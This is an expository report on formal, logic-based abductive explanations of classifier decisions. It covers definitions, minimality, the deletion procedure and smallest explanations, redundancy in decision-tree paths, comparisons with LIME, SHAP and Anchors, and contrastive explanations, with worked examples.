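# Formal Definitions of Abductive Explanations for Classifier Decisions

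## Classifiers, instances and the question an abductive explanation answers

A classifier is a function that takes a description of something, such as a loan application or a scanned digit, and returns one class from a fixed list. A formal abductive explanation of one of its decisions is a set of input features whose observed values guarantee that decision, however the other features vary. The guarantee covers every input under consideration, and a suitable program can prove that it holds. The study of such explanations, known as formal or logic-based explainability, dates from 2018 and is part of explainable artificial intelligence, which aims to make the decisions of machine-learning models understandable to people.

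An abductive explanation identifies which of the observed values were enough for the classifier to assign this class, whatever the other values had been. This answers one narrow version of the question of why, for example, a bank's model refused a loan. Someone asking that question may instead want an account of the training data or the bank's policy.

### Features, inputs and classes

The notation in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) is common in the field. A classifier has m features, numbered 1 to m, and each feature i takes values from a domain Dᵢ. The domain is {0, 1} for a yes-or-no feature and may be an interval such as [0, 1] for the brightness of a pixel. The input space 𝔽 is the product D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₘ, the set of all ways to choose one value from each domain. A classifier with three yes-or-no features and a fourth feature with three values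 has 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible inputs.

Because 𝔽 is a product, it contains every combination of feature values, including unrealistic ones. For example, if a table of animals has the features "gives milk" and "has feathers", 𝔽 contains feathered animals that give milk. Much of the variety among the definitions comes from whether they require an explanation to hold for such combinations too.

The classifier is a total function κ from 𝔽 to the set of classes, so it assigns exactly one class to every input, sensible or not. Marques-Silva also requires that κ not be constant. An instance is a pair (v, c), where v = (v₁, …, vₘ) is a specific input and c = κ(v) is its predicted class. An explanation accounts for c even if the true class of the object is different. The letter x denotes an arbitrary input. An explanation divides the features into fixed features, which keep their values from v,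 and free features, which may vary.

### Quantifiers and prime implicants on a truth table

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) uses a university admissions classifier small enough to write out in full. Each applicant has four yes-or-no features: work experience (W), new applicant (N, meaning no earlier application), entrance exam passed (E) and good grades (G). A simple probabilistic model uses them to compute the probability that the applicant belongs in the class "admit", and the classifier returns "admit" when that probability is at least 0.5.

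| N, E, G | W = 0 | W = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.0002, reject | 0.0354, reject |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.0426, reject | 0.9057, admit |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.0006, reject | 0.1218, reject |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.1438, reject | 0.9732, admit |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.0016, reject | 0.2552, reject |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.2933, reject | 0.9890, admit |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.0060, reject | 0.5642, admit |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.6105, admit | 0.9971, admit |

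Take the applicant with all four features, v = (1, 1, 1, 1) in the order W, N, E, G, whose class is "admit". Suppose someone proposes that work experience and good grades were enough. In symbols the proposal reads

∀x ∈ 𝔽: (W = 1 ∧ G = 1) → κ(x) = admit.

The sign ∀ means "for all", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. For the twelve inputs that lack work experience or good grades, the left side is false, so the implication holds. The other four inputs all have the class "admit", so it holds for them too, and the proposal is true.

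If only work experience is fixed, eight inputs match, and three of them, including (1, 0, 0, 0), have the class "reject". A "for all" statement of this form fails exactly when there exists (∃) an input that matches the fixed values but has a class other than c. Such an input is called a counterexample. One counterexample is enough to refute a proposed explanation, but confirming the explanation requires showing that every matching input has class c. A reader can do this by inspection when the table has sixteen rows. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 features, and even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ inputs, so a proof has to replace inspection.

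A conjunction of feature values such as W = 1 ∧ G = 1 is an implicant of a class if every input that satisfies it has that class. It is a prime implicant if removing any one of its conditions stops it being an implicant. W = 1 ∧ G = 1 is a prime implicant of "admit" because neither work experience nor grades alone guarantees admission. For example, (0, 0, 0, 1) satisfies G = 1 but has the class "reject". Adding N = 1 gives an implicant that is not prime. The class "admit" has two other prime implicants, W = 1 ∧ N = 1 ∧ E = 1 and N = 1 ∧ E = 1 ∧ G = 1. An implicant guarantees the class but not the model's confidence in it. Every input that satisfies W = 1 ∧ N = 1 ∧ E = 1 is admitted, but the model's probability of admission can be as low as 0.5642, compared with 0.9971 for v.

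Prime implicants are properties of the classifier as a whole. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) describes an abductive explanation as a prime implicant that is also true of the given input. All three prime implicants are true of the applicant with every feature, who therefore has three explanations. The applicant (0, 1, 1, 1) has no work experience, so the only explanation is N = 1 ∧ E = 1 ∧ G = 1.

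### Abduction, and what becomes of it in a classifier

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would account for it. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* (Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues) defines the logical version with two conditions. Given a background theory T and an observation O, a hypothesis φ must be consistent with T, and φ and T together must entail O, meaning that O is true whenever both φ and T are. If the theory is x > 0 and the observation is x + y > 0, then y ≥ 0 is a solution, and so is the stronger hypothesis y = 10. Consistency is required because contradictory premises entail everything, so a hypothesis that contradicted T would otherwise explain any observation.

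Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, carried this scheme over to classifiers:

| Part of an abduction problem | Counterpart in a classifier | In the admissions example |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate hypotheses | The statements xᵢ = vᵢ, one per feature | W = 1, N = 1, E = 1, G = 1 |
| Background theory | Constraints that encode κ | The truth table |
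| Observation | The class c | "Admit" |
| Explanation | Hypotheses that entail the class | W = 1 and G = 1 |

Consistency is guaranteed because v satisfies all the hypotheses and the theory together, so only entailment needs to be checked. A constraint solver can do this indirectly by looking for a common solution to the chosen hypotheses, the encoded classifier and the statement that the class is not c. The hypotheses entail class c if there is no such solution, and any solution found is a counterexample to the entailment.

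The same step connects abduction with prime implicants. The hypotheses and the theory together entail the class exactly when the hypotheses alone entail the conditional "if the theory holds, then the class is c". A set of hypotheses that entails this conditional, but no longer does if any hypothesis is removed, is a prime implicant of it. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) therefore treats the two views as equivalent, but prefers the abductive one because it also covers features with many values and models that predict numbers.

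The word "abductive" can mislead here. A doctor who reasons from a fever to an infection guesses at something unseen. When we explain a classifier's decision, every candidate hypothesis is already known to be true because v is given, and the task is to find which of them suffice for that decision. Kolárik and colleagues add that logical abduction would allow any formula as a hypothesis, such as a bound on the sum of two features, so a list of fixed feature values is a restricted form of it.

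### Where the notion came from

Two research groups arrived at the idea independently. Shih and colleagues worked with Bayesian network classifiers, which compute class probabilities from a graph of dependencies. They compiled each classifier into a decision diagram, a compact graph with the same input-output behaviour, and read off what they called PI-explanations (for "prime implicant"). Ignatiev and colleagues instead encoded a model (a small neural network in their experiments) as constraints and queried a solver about one instance at a time.

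In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) renamed the PI-explanation a "sufficient reason". In their example, a different admissions classifier admits two applicants, Greg and Susan. Greg has passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but doesn't have high grades. Passing the exam and having applied before is a sufficient reason for admitting him, as is passing the exam and having work experience. Susan is a first-time applicant without work experience. Her only sufficient reason is passing the exam and having high grades, so she and Greg have no sufficient reason in common even though both are admitted.

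The two founding papers also share a test case, the record of one Republican member of the US House of Representatives on sixteen key votes. Shih and colleagues used a Bayesian classifier that predicts party from votes and found 30 explanations of the class "Republican", the shortest with nine votes. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same data and obtained explanations with three to five votes. They suggested that neural networks may generalise better. But the comparison is weak evidence about the two methods, because each explanation is exact for its own classifier and the classifiers are different functions.

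### How the guarantee differs from LIME, SHAP and Anchors

The most widely used explainers provide no such proof. Marques-Silva's 2024 survey divides them into feature attribution methods, such as LIME and SHAP, which give every feature a score, and feature selection methods, such as Anchors, which pick out a set of features. All three treat the classifier as a black box and query it on chosen inputs.

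LIME samples inputs close to v, fits a simpler model, often a linear one, to the classifier's outputs, and uses that model's coefficients as its scores. SHAP bases its scores on the Shapley value from game theory. For each feature, it goes through every set of the other features, holds that set at its observed values, and computes how much the expected output changes when the feature is held at its observed value too. It then averages these changes with fixed weights. In the admissions example, count "admit" as 1 and "reject" as 0, and let all sixteen inputs be equally likely. The exact SHAP scores for (1, 1, 1, 1) are then 19/96 (about 0.198) each for W and G, and 11/96 (about 0.115) each for N and E. They add up to 0.625, the difference between this applicant's output of 1 and the average output of 6/16.

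These are correct answers to a different question. They rank work experience and grades above the other two features, but they do not show that W and G suffice without N and E, or that W, N and E suffice without G. In practice, SHAP also approximates the scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions. A decisive one for SHAP is what it means for a feature to be absent. One can draw the absent feature's value from a reference distribution regardless of the other features, or condition on the features that are present. The two choices agree in general only when the features are independent.

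Anchors comes closest to an abductive explanation. It looks for a set of features that, when fixed, preserves the class with high probability, which it estimates by sampling. Shih and colleagues describe an anchor as a probabilistic extension of their own notion, which requires a probability of exactly 1. For the applicant above, fixing W and N preserves "admit" on three of the four matching inputs, or 75 per cent if all inputs are equally likely. A threshold of 70 per cent would accept the pair, although (1, 1, 0, 0) is a counterexample.

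*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) gives an example from a dataset of zoo animals. Its model has seven small trees, one per class, each of which tests a single feature and contributes a score. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this with four features: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the same dataset has all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The toad has no tail, which raises its amphibian score from −0.0547 to 0.0079, above its reptile score of −0.0445. The formal explanation for the pit viper has six features: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. By the same scores, the snake's venom could replace its tail in this explanation.

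They then trained larger tree models on five datasets and checked, for every distinct input, whether the explanation from LIME or Anchors had a counterexample anywhere in 𝔽. LIME needs a target size, which they set to the size of a formal explanation.

| Dataset | LIME explanations with a counterexample | Anchors explanations with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 61.3% | 80.5% |
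| lending | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| recidivism | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| compas (reoffending) | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| german (credit) | 85.3% | 99.7% |

The test is severe because 𝔽 includes combinations that never occur. Anchors guarantees only a high probability on the inputs it samples, so one counterexample on an unrealistic input does not violate its guarantee. But some failures occur on realistic inputs, as the toad shows. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) took background knowledge about the features into account when judging correctness. SHAP then did best, ahead of Anchors and LIME, but none of the three reached full correctness on most of the datasets. For neural networks, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that the sets of features from sampling-based explainers were insufficient in most cases.

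### Distances and adversarial examples

Distance-restricted explanations require the class to stay the same only on inputs close to v, so their definition needs a measure of distance. Four measures recur in the literature, shown here for v = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), whose features differ by 0.3, 0 and 0.4.

| Distance | Rule | Value |
|---|---|---|
| l₀ | Number of features that differ | 2 |
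| l₁ | Sum of the absolute differences | 0.3 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| l₂ | Square root of the sum of squared differences | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| l∞ | Largest absolute difference | 0.4 |

The l₁, l₂ and l∞ distances come from norms. The l₀ distance does not, because doubling every difference leaves it unchanged, though it is still called a norm. The inputs within l∞ distance ε of v form a box, since each feature can change by up to ε independently of the others, while those within l₂ distance ε form a round ball. These distances can differ greatly in high dimensions. For example, brightening each of 784 pixels by 0.01 gives an l∞ distance of 0.01, an l₂ distance of 0.28, an l₁ distance of 7.84 and an l₀ distance of 784.

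An adversarial example is an input that lies very close to another input but receives a different class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a target class l, they looked for the change r with the smallest l₂ norm that gives x + r the class l and keeps every pixel within [0, 1]. Exact minimisation is hard, so they approximated it, and for every network and image they tried, they found an altered image that a person could hardly tell from the original. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe such changes as small but intentionally worst-case. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives essentially the same definition, describing a well-crafted change of very small norm that makes the network give a wrong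 output. These definitions start from a correctly classified input, so a new class is also an error. For explanations, only the change of class matters, whether or not the original class was correct, so an adversarial example for (v, c) at distance ε is an input within ε of v whose class is not c.

Szegedy and colleagues also measured how well random changes find such inputs. One of their networks for handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 100 units, misclassified every image after an adversarial change that averaged 0.058 per pixel. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, almost twice as large, caused no errors in the same network. They concluded that adversarial examples occupy pockets of the input space that are hard to find by randomly sampling around an input. An explainer that only samples can therefore test thousands of neighbours that keep the class c and still miss one that changes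 it.

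## Weak, subset-minimal and smallest explanations

The claim that work experience and good grades were enough to admit an applicant is one case of a general definition. Take an instance (v, c) and a set X of features, which is a subset of {1, …, m}. Marques-Silva calls X a weak abductive explanation, or weak AXp, if

∀x ∈ 𝔽: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) → κ(x) = c.

The features in X are the fixed features. The bracketed condition is true when x agrees with v on X, so the definition requires every such x in 𝔽 to have class c.

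In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) write the same condition as a substitution. The fixed features keep their observed values, the free features take their values from an arbitrary input z, and the class must stay the same for every z.

### What "weak" leaves out

A weak abductive explanation (AXp) may contain redundant features. An AXp is a weak AXp with no proper subset that is also a weak AXp. A smallest AXp has the fewest features of any AXp.

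Six of the sixteen possible sets of features are weak AXps for "admit" when the applicant has all four features: work experience (W), new applicant (N), entrance exam (E) and good grades (G).

| Fixed features | Inputs that match | Status |
|---|---|---|
| W, G | 4 | Smallest AXp |
| W, N, E | 2 | AXp |
| N, E, G | 2 | AXp |
| W, N, G | 2 | Weak AXp; N is superfluous |
| W, E, G | 2 | Weak AXp; E is superfluous |
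| W, N, E, G | 1 | Weak AXp; any one of the four is superfluous |

An AXp is called "weak" only because it may contain superfluous features. In every row, all the matching inputs have the class "admit", so a weak AXp gives the same kind of guarantee as an AXp, not a probabilistic one. These definitions use plain "AXp" for the minimal version, and "strong" explanation is best read as an informal name for it.

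The coverage of an explanation is the set of inputs that agree with its fixed values. Adding a superfluous feature can only shrink this set. The full set of features is always a weak AXp, because v is the only input that agrees with v everywhere, but it gives no information beyond κ(v) = c. The empty set is a weak AXp only for a constant classifier. Since κ is not constant, every AXp has at least one feature.

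### Why single removals are enough

Any superset of a weak AXp is also a weak AXp, a property known as monotonicity. To prove this, let X be a weak AXp, let Y be a superset of X, and take any input x that agrees with v on Y. Every feature in X is also in Y, so x agrees with v on X, and therefore κ(x) = c. This holds for every such x, so Y is a weak AXp. It follows that if a set is not a weak AXp, none of its subsets is one either.

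Monotonicity makes minimality much easier to test. By definition, a weak AXp X with k features is an AXp if none of its 2ᵏ − 1 proper subsets is a weak AXp. With monotonicity, it is enough to check the k subsets formed by removing one feature from X. Suppose some proper subset X′ of X is a weak AXp, and choose a feature t that is in X but not in X′. Then X without t contains X′, so by monotonicity it is also a weak AXp. Therefore, if none of the k subsets is a weak AXp, no proper subset of X is. For 20 features, this means 20 checks instead of 1,048,575.

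The shortcut depends on the absolute guarantee. Bassan and colleagues point out that monotonicity fails if a definition requires only that the class stay the same with high probability, because fixing one more feature can lower that probability.

### The deletion procedure

The most common way to compute an AXp starts from a weak AXp, usually the set of all features, and tests its features one by one. A solver checks whether the current set would still be a weak AXp without the feature being tested. If so, the procedure removes that feature permanently. If the solver finds a counterexample, the feature stays. Marques-Silva traces this method back to work by Leslie Valiant.

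The classifier κ(x) = f₁ ∨ f₂ gives class 1 when at least one of its two binary features is 1. A one-neuron network can compute it. The neuron outputs the larger of x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and 0, and the class is 1 if the output is positive. For the instance with v = (1, 0) and c = 1, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Start with X = {1, 2}.
2. Try to remove feature 1, which leaves only x₂ = 0 fixed. The input (0, 0) matches and has class 0, so feature 1 stays.
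3. Try to remove feature 2, which leaves only x₁ = 1 fixed. Both matching inputs, (1, 0) and (1, 1), have class 1, so feature 2 goes.

The result is {1}. For v = (0, 0), whose class is 0, the procedure can remove neither feature, so the only AXp is {1, 2}. For v = (1, 1), either feature suffices alone, so the procedure removes whichever it tries first and returns the other.

One pass over the features is enough, even though the set can keep shrinking after a feature is checked. If the procedure keeps feature t, then the current set without t is not a weak AXp. The final set without t is a subset of that set, so by monotonicity it is not a weak AXp either. A classifier with m features therefore needs m checks.

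The order of removal can change the size of the result as well as its members. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) uses a small decision tree that predicts whether someone reads or skips a message. The tree predicts that the person skips all long messages, and skips a short one only if it is a follow-up from an unknown author. It therefore classifies a long follow-up from an unknown author as "skips".

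| Step | Order: length, thread, author | Order: author, thread, length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length goes: follow-ups from unknown authors are always in "skips" | Author goes: long messages are always in "skips" |
| 2 | Thread stays: a short new message from an unknown author is in "reads" | Thread goes: long messages are always in "skips" |
| 3 | Author stays: a short follow-up from a known author is in "reads" | Length stays: a short new message from an unknown author is in "reads" |
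| Result | Thread and author | Length |

Both results are AXps, since neither contains an unnecessary feature, but one has twice as many features as the other. The two orders that begin with length give the larger AXp, and the other four possible orders give the smaller one.

Every AXp results from some order of trying to remove features. If the features outside a particular AXp come first, each of their removals succeeds, because the remaining set still contains the AXp. After that, no removal can succeed. Some order therefore produces a smallest AXp, but choosing that order requires knowing that AXp in advance.

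### Finding a smallest explanation

Marques-Silva adapts a different procedure from earlier work on inconsistent sets of constraints, and this one does guarantee the smallest size. It builds up from small candidates and uses their counterexamples to rule out others. Any counterexample differs from v in some features, and every weak AXp must fix at least one of them, since otherwise the counterexample would match all the values that the AXp fixes.

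For the message above, the first candidate is the empty set. A short new message from an unknown author refutes it and differs from v in length and thread, so every weak AXp must fix length or thread. Suppose the next candidate is thread alone. A short follow-up from a known author refutes it and differs from v in length and author, so every weak AXp must also fix length or author. The smallest set that meets both requirements is length alone, and it has no counterexample. The procedure stops there, because every weak AXp must meet both requirements and so cannot be smaller than this set.

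Guaranteeing that an explanation is a smallest one takes more computation. Each round searches for the smallest set that meets all the requirements, and there may be many rounds. Even for decision trees, where finding a single AXp takes only polynomial time, finding a smallest one is NP-hard.

### How many explanations one decision can have

Neither kind of minimality makes an explanation unique. Imagine a classifier whose yes-or-no features come in k pairs, and which gives class 1 when every pair contains at least one 1:

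κ(x) = (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₃ ∨ x₄) ∧ … ∧ (x₂ₖ₋₁ ∨ x₂ₖ).

Let v consist entirely of ones. If both features of some pair are free, setting both to 0 changes the class, so a weak AXp must fix at least one feature from each pair. Fixing one from each pair is also enough. Every AXp therefore fixes exactly one feature per pair, which gives 2ᵏ AXps. With 40 features, this single decision has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 AXps. Each has 20 features, so each is also a smallest AXp.

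A classifier that predicts class 1 exactly when at least 10 of its 20 binary features are 1 has still more AXps. Any 10 features form an AXp for the all-ones input, which gives 184,756 AXps. This is the maximum for 20 features by Sperner's theorem, because no AXp can contain another.

When a decision has several AXps, each one omits features that appear in others. The applicant in the admissions example has three, and no feature belongs to all of them. If told only "work experience and good grades", the applicant would be wrong to infer that the entrance exam played no part, since the exam belongs to both of the other AXps.

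A feature in an AXp is not necessarily a cause of the decision. For κ(x) = f₁ ∨ f₂ and v = (1, 1), the set {1} is an AXp, yet changing feature 1 to 0 does not change the class, because feature 2 is still 1. An AXp identifies features whose values suffice for the class, which can differ from the features the class depends on. It also does not identify causes outside the classifier. A model might predict an infection from a blood test, and the test result alone might be an AXp, although the result did not cause the infection.

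### Redundant features in decision-tree paths

In a decision tree, the features tested on the path that an input v follows from the root to a leaf form a weak AXp, because any input that agrees with v on those features follows the same path. Many people regard decision trees as interpretable because this path can serve as an explanation. But the path may contain superfluous features, in which case it is not an AXp. Izza and colleagues measured how often this happens.

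One of their examples is a tree for tic-tac-toe, produced by a tool for learning optimal sparse trees. Each of its five features records whether player x occupies a particular square. For v = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), the path tests the centre, top left, bottom right, bottom left and top right squares. If only bottom right and top right are fixed, the class stays the same for all eight combinations of the other three features, so those three, 60 per cent of the path, are superfluous.

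For some functions, no choice of tree can avoid this. Izza and colleagues prove this for κ(x) = x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ … ∨ xₘ, which extends the earlier example to m features. Whichever feature the root tests, a value of 1 makes the class 1, and a value of 0 leaves the same problem with one feature fewer. Every tree therefore has a path on which the first m − 1 features tested are 0 and the last is 1. For an input that follows this path, the path explanation has m features, even in the smallest possible tree, but the last feature alone is an AXp.

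To see how common redundancy is in practice, they trained trees on 67 public datasets with two learning tools, Interpretable AI (IAI) and Incremental Tree Induction (ITI). They counted a path as redundant if it contained at least one superfluous feature.

| Measure | IAI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant paths, average | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Share of the input space on redundant paths, average | 20.1% | 37.7% |
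| Share of the input space on redundant paths, highest | 89% | 98% |
| Time to remove the redundancy from a tree, average | 0.06 s | 0.29 s |

The averages combine datasets with very different results. In the IAI tree for a dataset of car evaluations, 86 per cent of the paths were redundant, and on those paths an average of 45 per cent of the features were superfluous. The IAI tree for one dataset of handwritten digits had no redundant paths. The shares of the input space count every combination of values equally, so they do not measure the proportion of real cases that would receive an overlong explanation.

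Deep trees gave more extreme results. In an ITI tree trained on thyroid data, one path had length 40, while its AXps had five or six features. Part of this gap arises because ITI trees can test the same feature several times along a path. In another dataset, a path of length 10 had 39 different AXps with between two and four features each, so an arbitrary run of the deletion procedure could return an explanation twice as large as necessary.

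These figures cover only explanations whose features are all on the path. In the message example, the path for a long message tests only length, so it would not yield the AXp "thread and author". Izza and colleagues exclude such explanations because they give little insight into the path.

They conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. The condition matters because someone may find a redundant path easier to follow than a bare list of features. But removing the redundancy takes a fraction of a second, so there is little reason not to offer the shorter explanation as well.

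### How much smaller the smallest explanation is

An AXp from the deletion procedure can be larger than necessary. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) indicates how much larger for linear models that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Such a model computes a score s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ + b. It gives the positive class if the score is above an upper threshold and the negative class if it is below a lower one. It rejects the input if the score is between the two thresholds, for instance so that a person can decide.

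When the model accepts an input, a simple calculation finds a smallest AXp. An example is the score s(x) = 4x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 1, where all features are between 0 and 1, the upper threshold is 0.5, and the input v = (1, 0, 1) has a score of 5.

| Feature | Observed contribution | Lowest possible contribution | Gain from fixing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

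If all features are free, the score can fall to 0 − 2 + 0 − 1 = −3. Each fixed feature raises this lowest possible score by its gain, so the gains of the fixed features must add up to more than 3.5. Feature 1 alone is enough, and so are features 2 and 3 together. Both sets are AXps, and a deletion procedure that tries removing feature 1 first returns the larger one.

Fernandes and Rocha instead sort the features by gain and fix them in descending order until the total gain is high enough. No set of k features has a greater total gain than the top k, so the result is a smallest AXp. Sorting dominates the running time, which grows in proportion to m log m.

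Rejected inputs are harder to explain because the score must stay between the two thresholds. Fixing a feature raises the lowest possible score and reduces the highest, but may change one much more than the other, so no single ranking of features works. The authors use an integer program for these inputs. It has one variable per feature, equal to 1 if the feature is fixed and 0 if it is free, and minimises the sum of the variables while keeping both extreme scores within the thresholds.

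They tested this method on ten public datasets and compared it with AbLinRO, an earlier method that returns an AXp but not necessarily a smallest one. The table gives the average number of fixed features for five of the datasets.

| Dataset (number of features) | Accepted: smallest | Accepted: AbLinRO | Rejected: smallest | Rejected: AbLinRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer (30) | 1.69 | 1.69 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
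| Heart Disease (13) | 7.15 | 7.44 | 6.84 | 6.61 |
| Credit Card (29) | 15.76 | 20.33 | 17.33 | 20.44 |
| Sonar (60) | 42.33 | 52.44 | 39.33 | 48.80 |
| MNIST digits, 3 or 8 (784) | 253.2 | 361.3 | 533.0 | 573.3 |

The difference is zero on Breast Cancer and large on the accepted MNIST images, where AbLinRO's explanations are 43 per cent larger on average, though the MNIST figures come from only 41 images. On rejected Heart Disease cases, the "smallest" explanations have the higher average size, which is puzzling because a smallest AXp cannot have more features than another AXp for the same input. The paper does not explain this, so small differences elsewhere in the table deserve some caution.

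The new method was also much faster, taking about 23 milliseconds for an accepted MNIST image against 68 seconds for AbLinRO. AbLinRO solves a separate optimisation problem for each feature, but for a linear model the lowest possible score can be computed with a short sum. A deletion procedure could use the same sum instead of a solver, so the difference in speed does not mean that smallest explanations are easier to find.

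Even a smallest explanation may be too large to be much use to a person. For one rejected digit, a smallest explanation fixed 417 of the 784 pixels, compared with 495 for AbLinRO. A shorter explanation would not fully guarantee the rejection. Fernandes and Rocha note that some pixels in such explanations may lie outside the digit's visible stroke, because the classifier can rely on the background.

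### Names in the literature

Different authors use different names for the three notions.

| Notion | Other names |
|---|---|
| Weak AXp | Local sufficient reason (Bassan and colleagues) |
| AXp | PI-explanation (Shih and colleagues); sufficient reason (Darwiche and Hirth); subset-minimal local sufficient reason (Bassan and colleagues) |
| Smallest AXp | Minimum-size abductive explanation (Fernandes and Rocha); cardinally minimal local sufficient reason (Bassan and colleagues) |

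The term "sufficient reason" needs the most care, because Darwiche and Hirth include minimality in its definition and Bassan and colleagues do not. "Abductive explanation" usually includes minimality too, but Fernandes and Rocha drop that requirement when they define explanations of rejected inputs, and then ask for the smallest explanation. Marques-Silva also uses "counterexample" for a minimal set of feature values that rules out class c, whereas in this report it means a single input.

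"Global" has two meanings as well. Marques-Silva defines a global abductive explanation as a prime implicant of a class, which need not match any particular input. For κ(x) = f₁ ∨ f₂ and class 1, the global abductive explanations are f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 1. Bassan and colleagues define a global sufficient reason as one set of features that suffices for every input, whatever its class. For the same classifier, the only such set is {1, 2}, because both features are needed to guarantee the prediction for (0, 0).

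## Which inputs the definition covers, and the link to contrastive explanations

The definitions so far quantify over the whole input space 𝔽. A more general version replaces 𝔽 with a set R of admissible inputs, which must contain v. A set X of features is a weak AXp over R if

∀x ∈ R: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) → κ(x) = c.

The definitions of AXps and smallest AXps over R are the same as before, except that a counterexample must belong to R. The main versions in the literature differ only in their choice of R.

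| Admissible inputs R | Resulting explanation |
|---|---|
| All of 𝔽 | Unrestricted |
| The inputs in 𝔽 that satisfy stated constraints | Domain-restricted |
| A finite dataset that contains v | Sample-based |
| The inputs in 𝔽 within distance ε of v | Distance-restricted |

These choices overlap. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) point out in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* that 𝔽 is itself a ball around v, because every input differs from v in at most m features and so lies within l₀ distance m of v. A definition can also combine restrictions, for example by admitting only feasible inputs within distance ε of v.

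The proof of monotonicity does not depend on any property of 𝔽, so monotonicity holds for every R. The single-removal test for minimality and the deletion procedure therefore still work, provided the solver can restrict its search to R.

### What happens when R shrinks

Let R′ be a subset of R that still contains v. Every weak AXp over R is also a weak AXp over R′, because a statement that holds for all inputs in R holds for all inputs in R′. An AXp over R may not be minimal over R′, but deleting its superfluous features leaves an AXp over R′. Every AXp over R therefore contains an AXp over R′, and the smallest AXp over R′ is no larger than the smallest over R.

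Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, prove this for feasible inputs. Two of their examples show what can happen to the explanations. Both explain v = (0, 0) and have two binary features and a constraint that rules out the input (1, 0).

| Classifier | AXps over 𝔽 | AXps over the three feasible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| κ(x) = f₁ ∨ f₂ | {1, 2} | {2} |
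| κ(x) = ¬f₁ | {1} | {1}, {2} |

For f₁ ∨ f₂, the constraint makes feature 1 superfluous, since an input with x₂ = 0 must also have x₁ = 0. For ¬f₁, the same constraint creates a new AXp, {2}, that shares no feature with the old one. This classifier doesn't use feature 2, but every feasible input with x₂ = 0 gets the same decision. An AXp over R can therefore reflect a regularity in R rather than anything the classifier computes.

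*Distance-Restricted Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the corresponding result for balls: a weak AXp within distance η is also a weak AXp within any smaller distance ε. The paper introduces this result with the incorrect statement that the number of weak AXps does not decrease as the distance grows, but its formal proposition has the right direction.

### Contrastive explanations

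An abductive explanation answers the question "why this class?". A contrastive explanation answers "why not another class?" by identifying features whose change could alter the decision. A set Y of features is a weak contrastive explanation (weak CXp) over R if

∃x ∈ R: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i outside Y) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c.

A set of features Y is a weak CXp if some counterexample differs from v only in features in Y. A CXp is a weak CXp with no proper subset that is also a weak CXp.

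In the earlier decision tree for messages, the person reads a short new message from a known author. Length is a CXp for this decision, because the person skips all long messages. Thread and author together form another CXp, because the person skips a short follow-up from an unknown author but would still read the message if only one of these two features changed.

A CXp shows that changing its features can change the class, but not that every such change will. It also assumes that all other features keep their values. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a stronger notion that removes both limitations. In the paper's example, κ(x) = (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ x₃ and v = (1, 0, 0), which has class 0. Feature 2 is a CXp because (1, 1, 0) has class 1. The paper then computes an AXp for (1, 1, 0), which is {1, 2}, to find what else this change relies on.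 The stronger explanation is therefore "set x₂ to 1 and keep x₁ at 1", which guarantees class 1 whatever the value of x₃.

### Difference sets and duality

For a counterexample x in R, let D(x) be the set of features on which x differs from v. D(x) is never empty, because v has class c and x does not. It does not include how much the features differ.

*A set X is a weak AXp over R exactly when it intersects the difference set of every counterexample in R.* As in the search for a smallest AXp, for each counterexample, a weak AXp must fix a feature on which that counterexample differs from v. Conversely, if X intersects every difference set, no counterexample agrees with v on all of X, so X is a weak AXp.

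*A set Y is a weak CXp over R exactly when it contains the difference set of some counterexample in R.* This restates the definition, because x agrees with v on every feature outside Y exactly when D(x) is a subset of Y. The CXps are therefore the minimal difference sets, those that contain no other.

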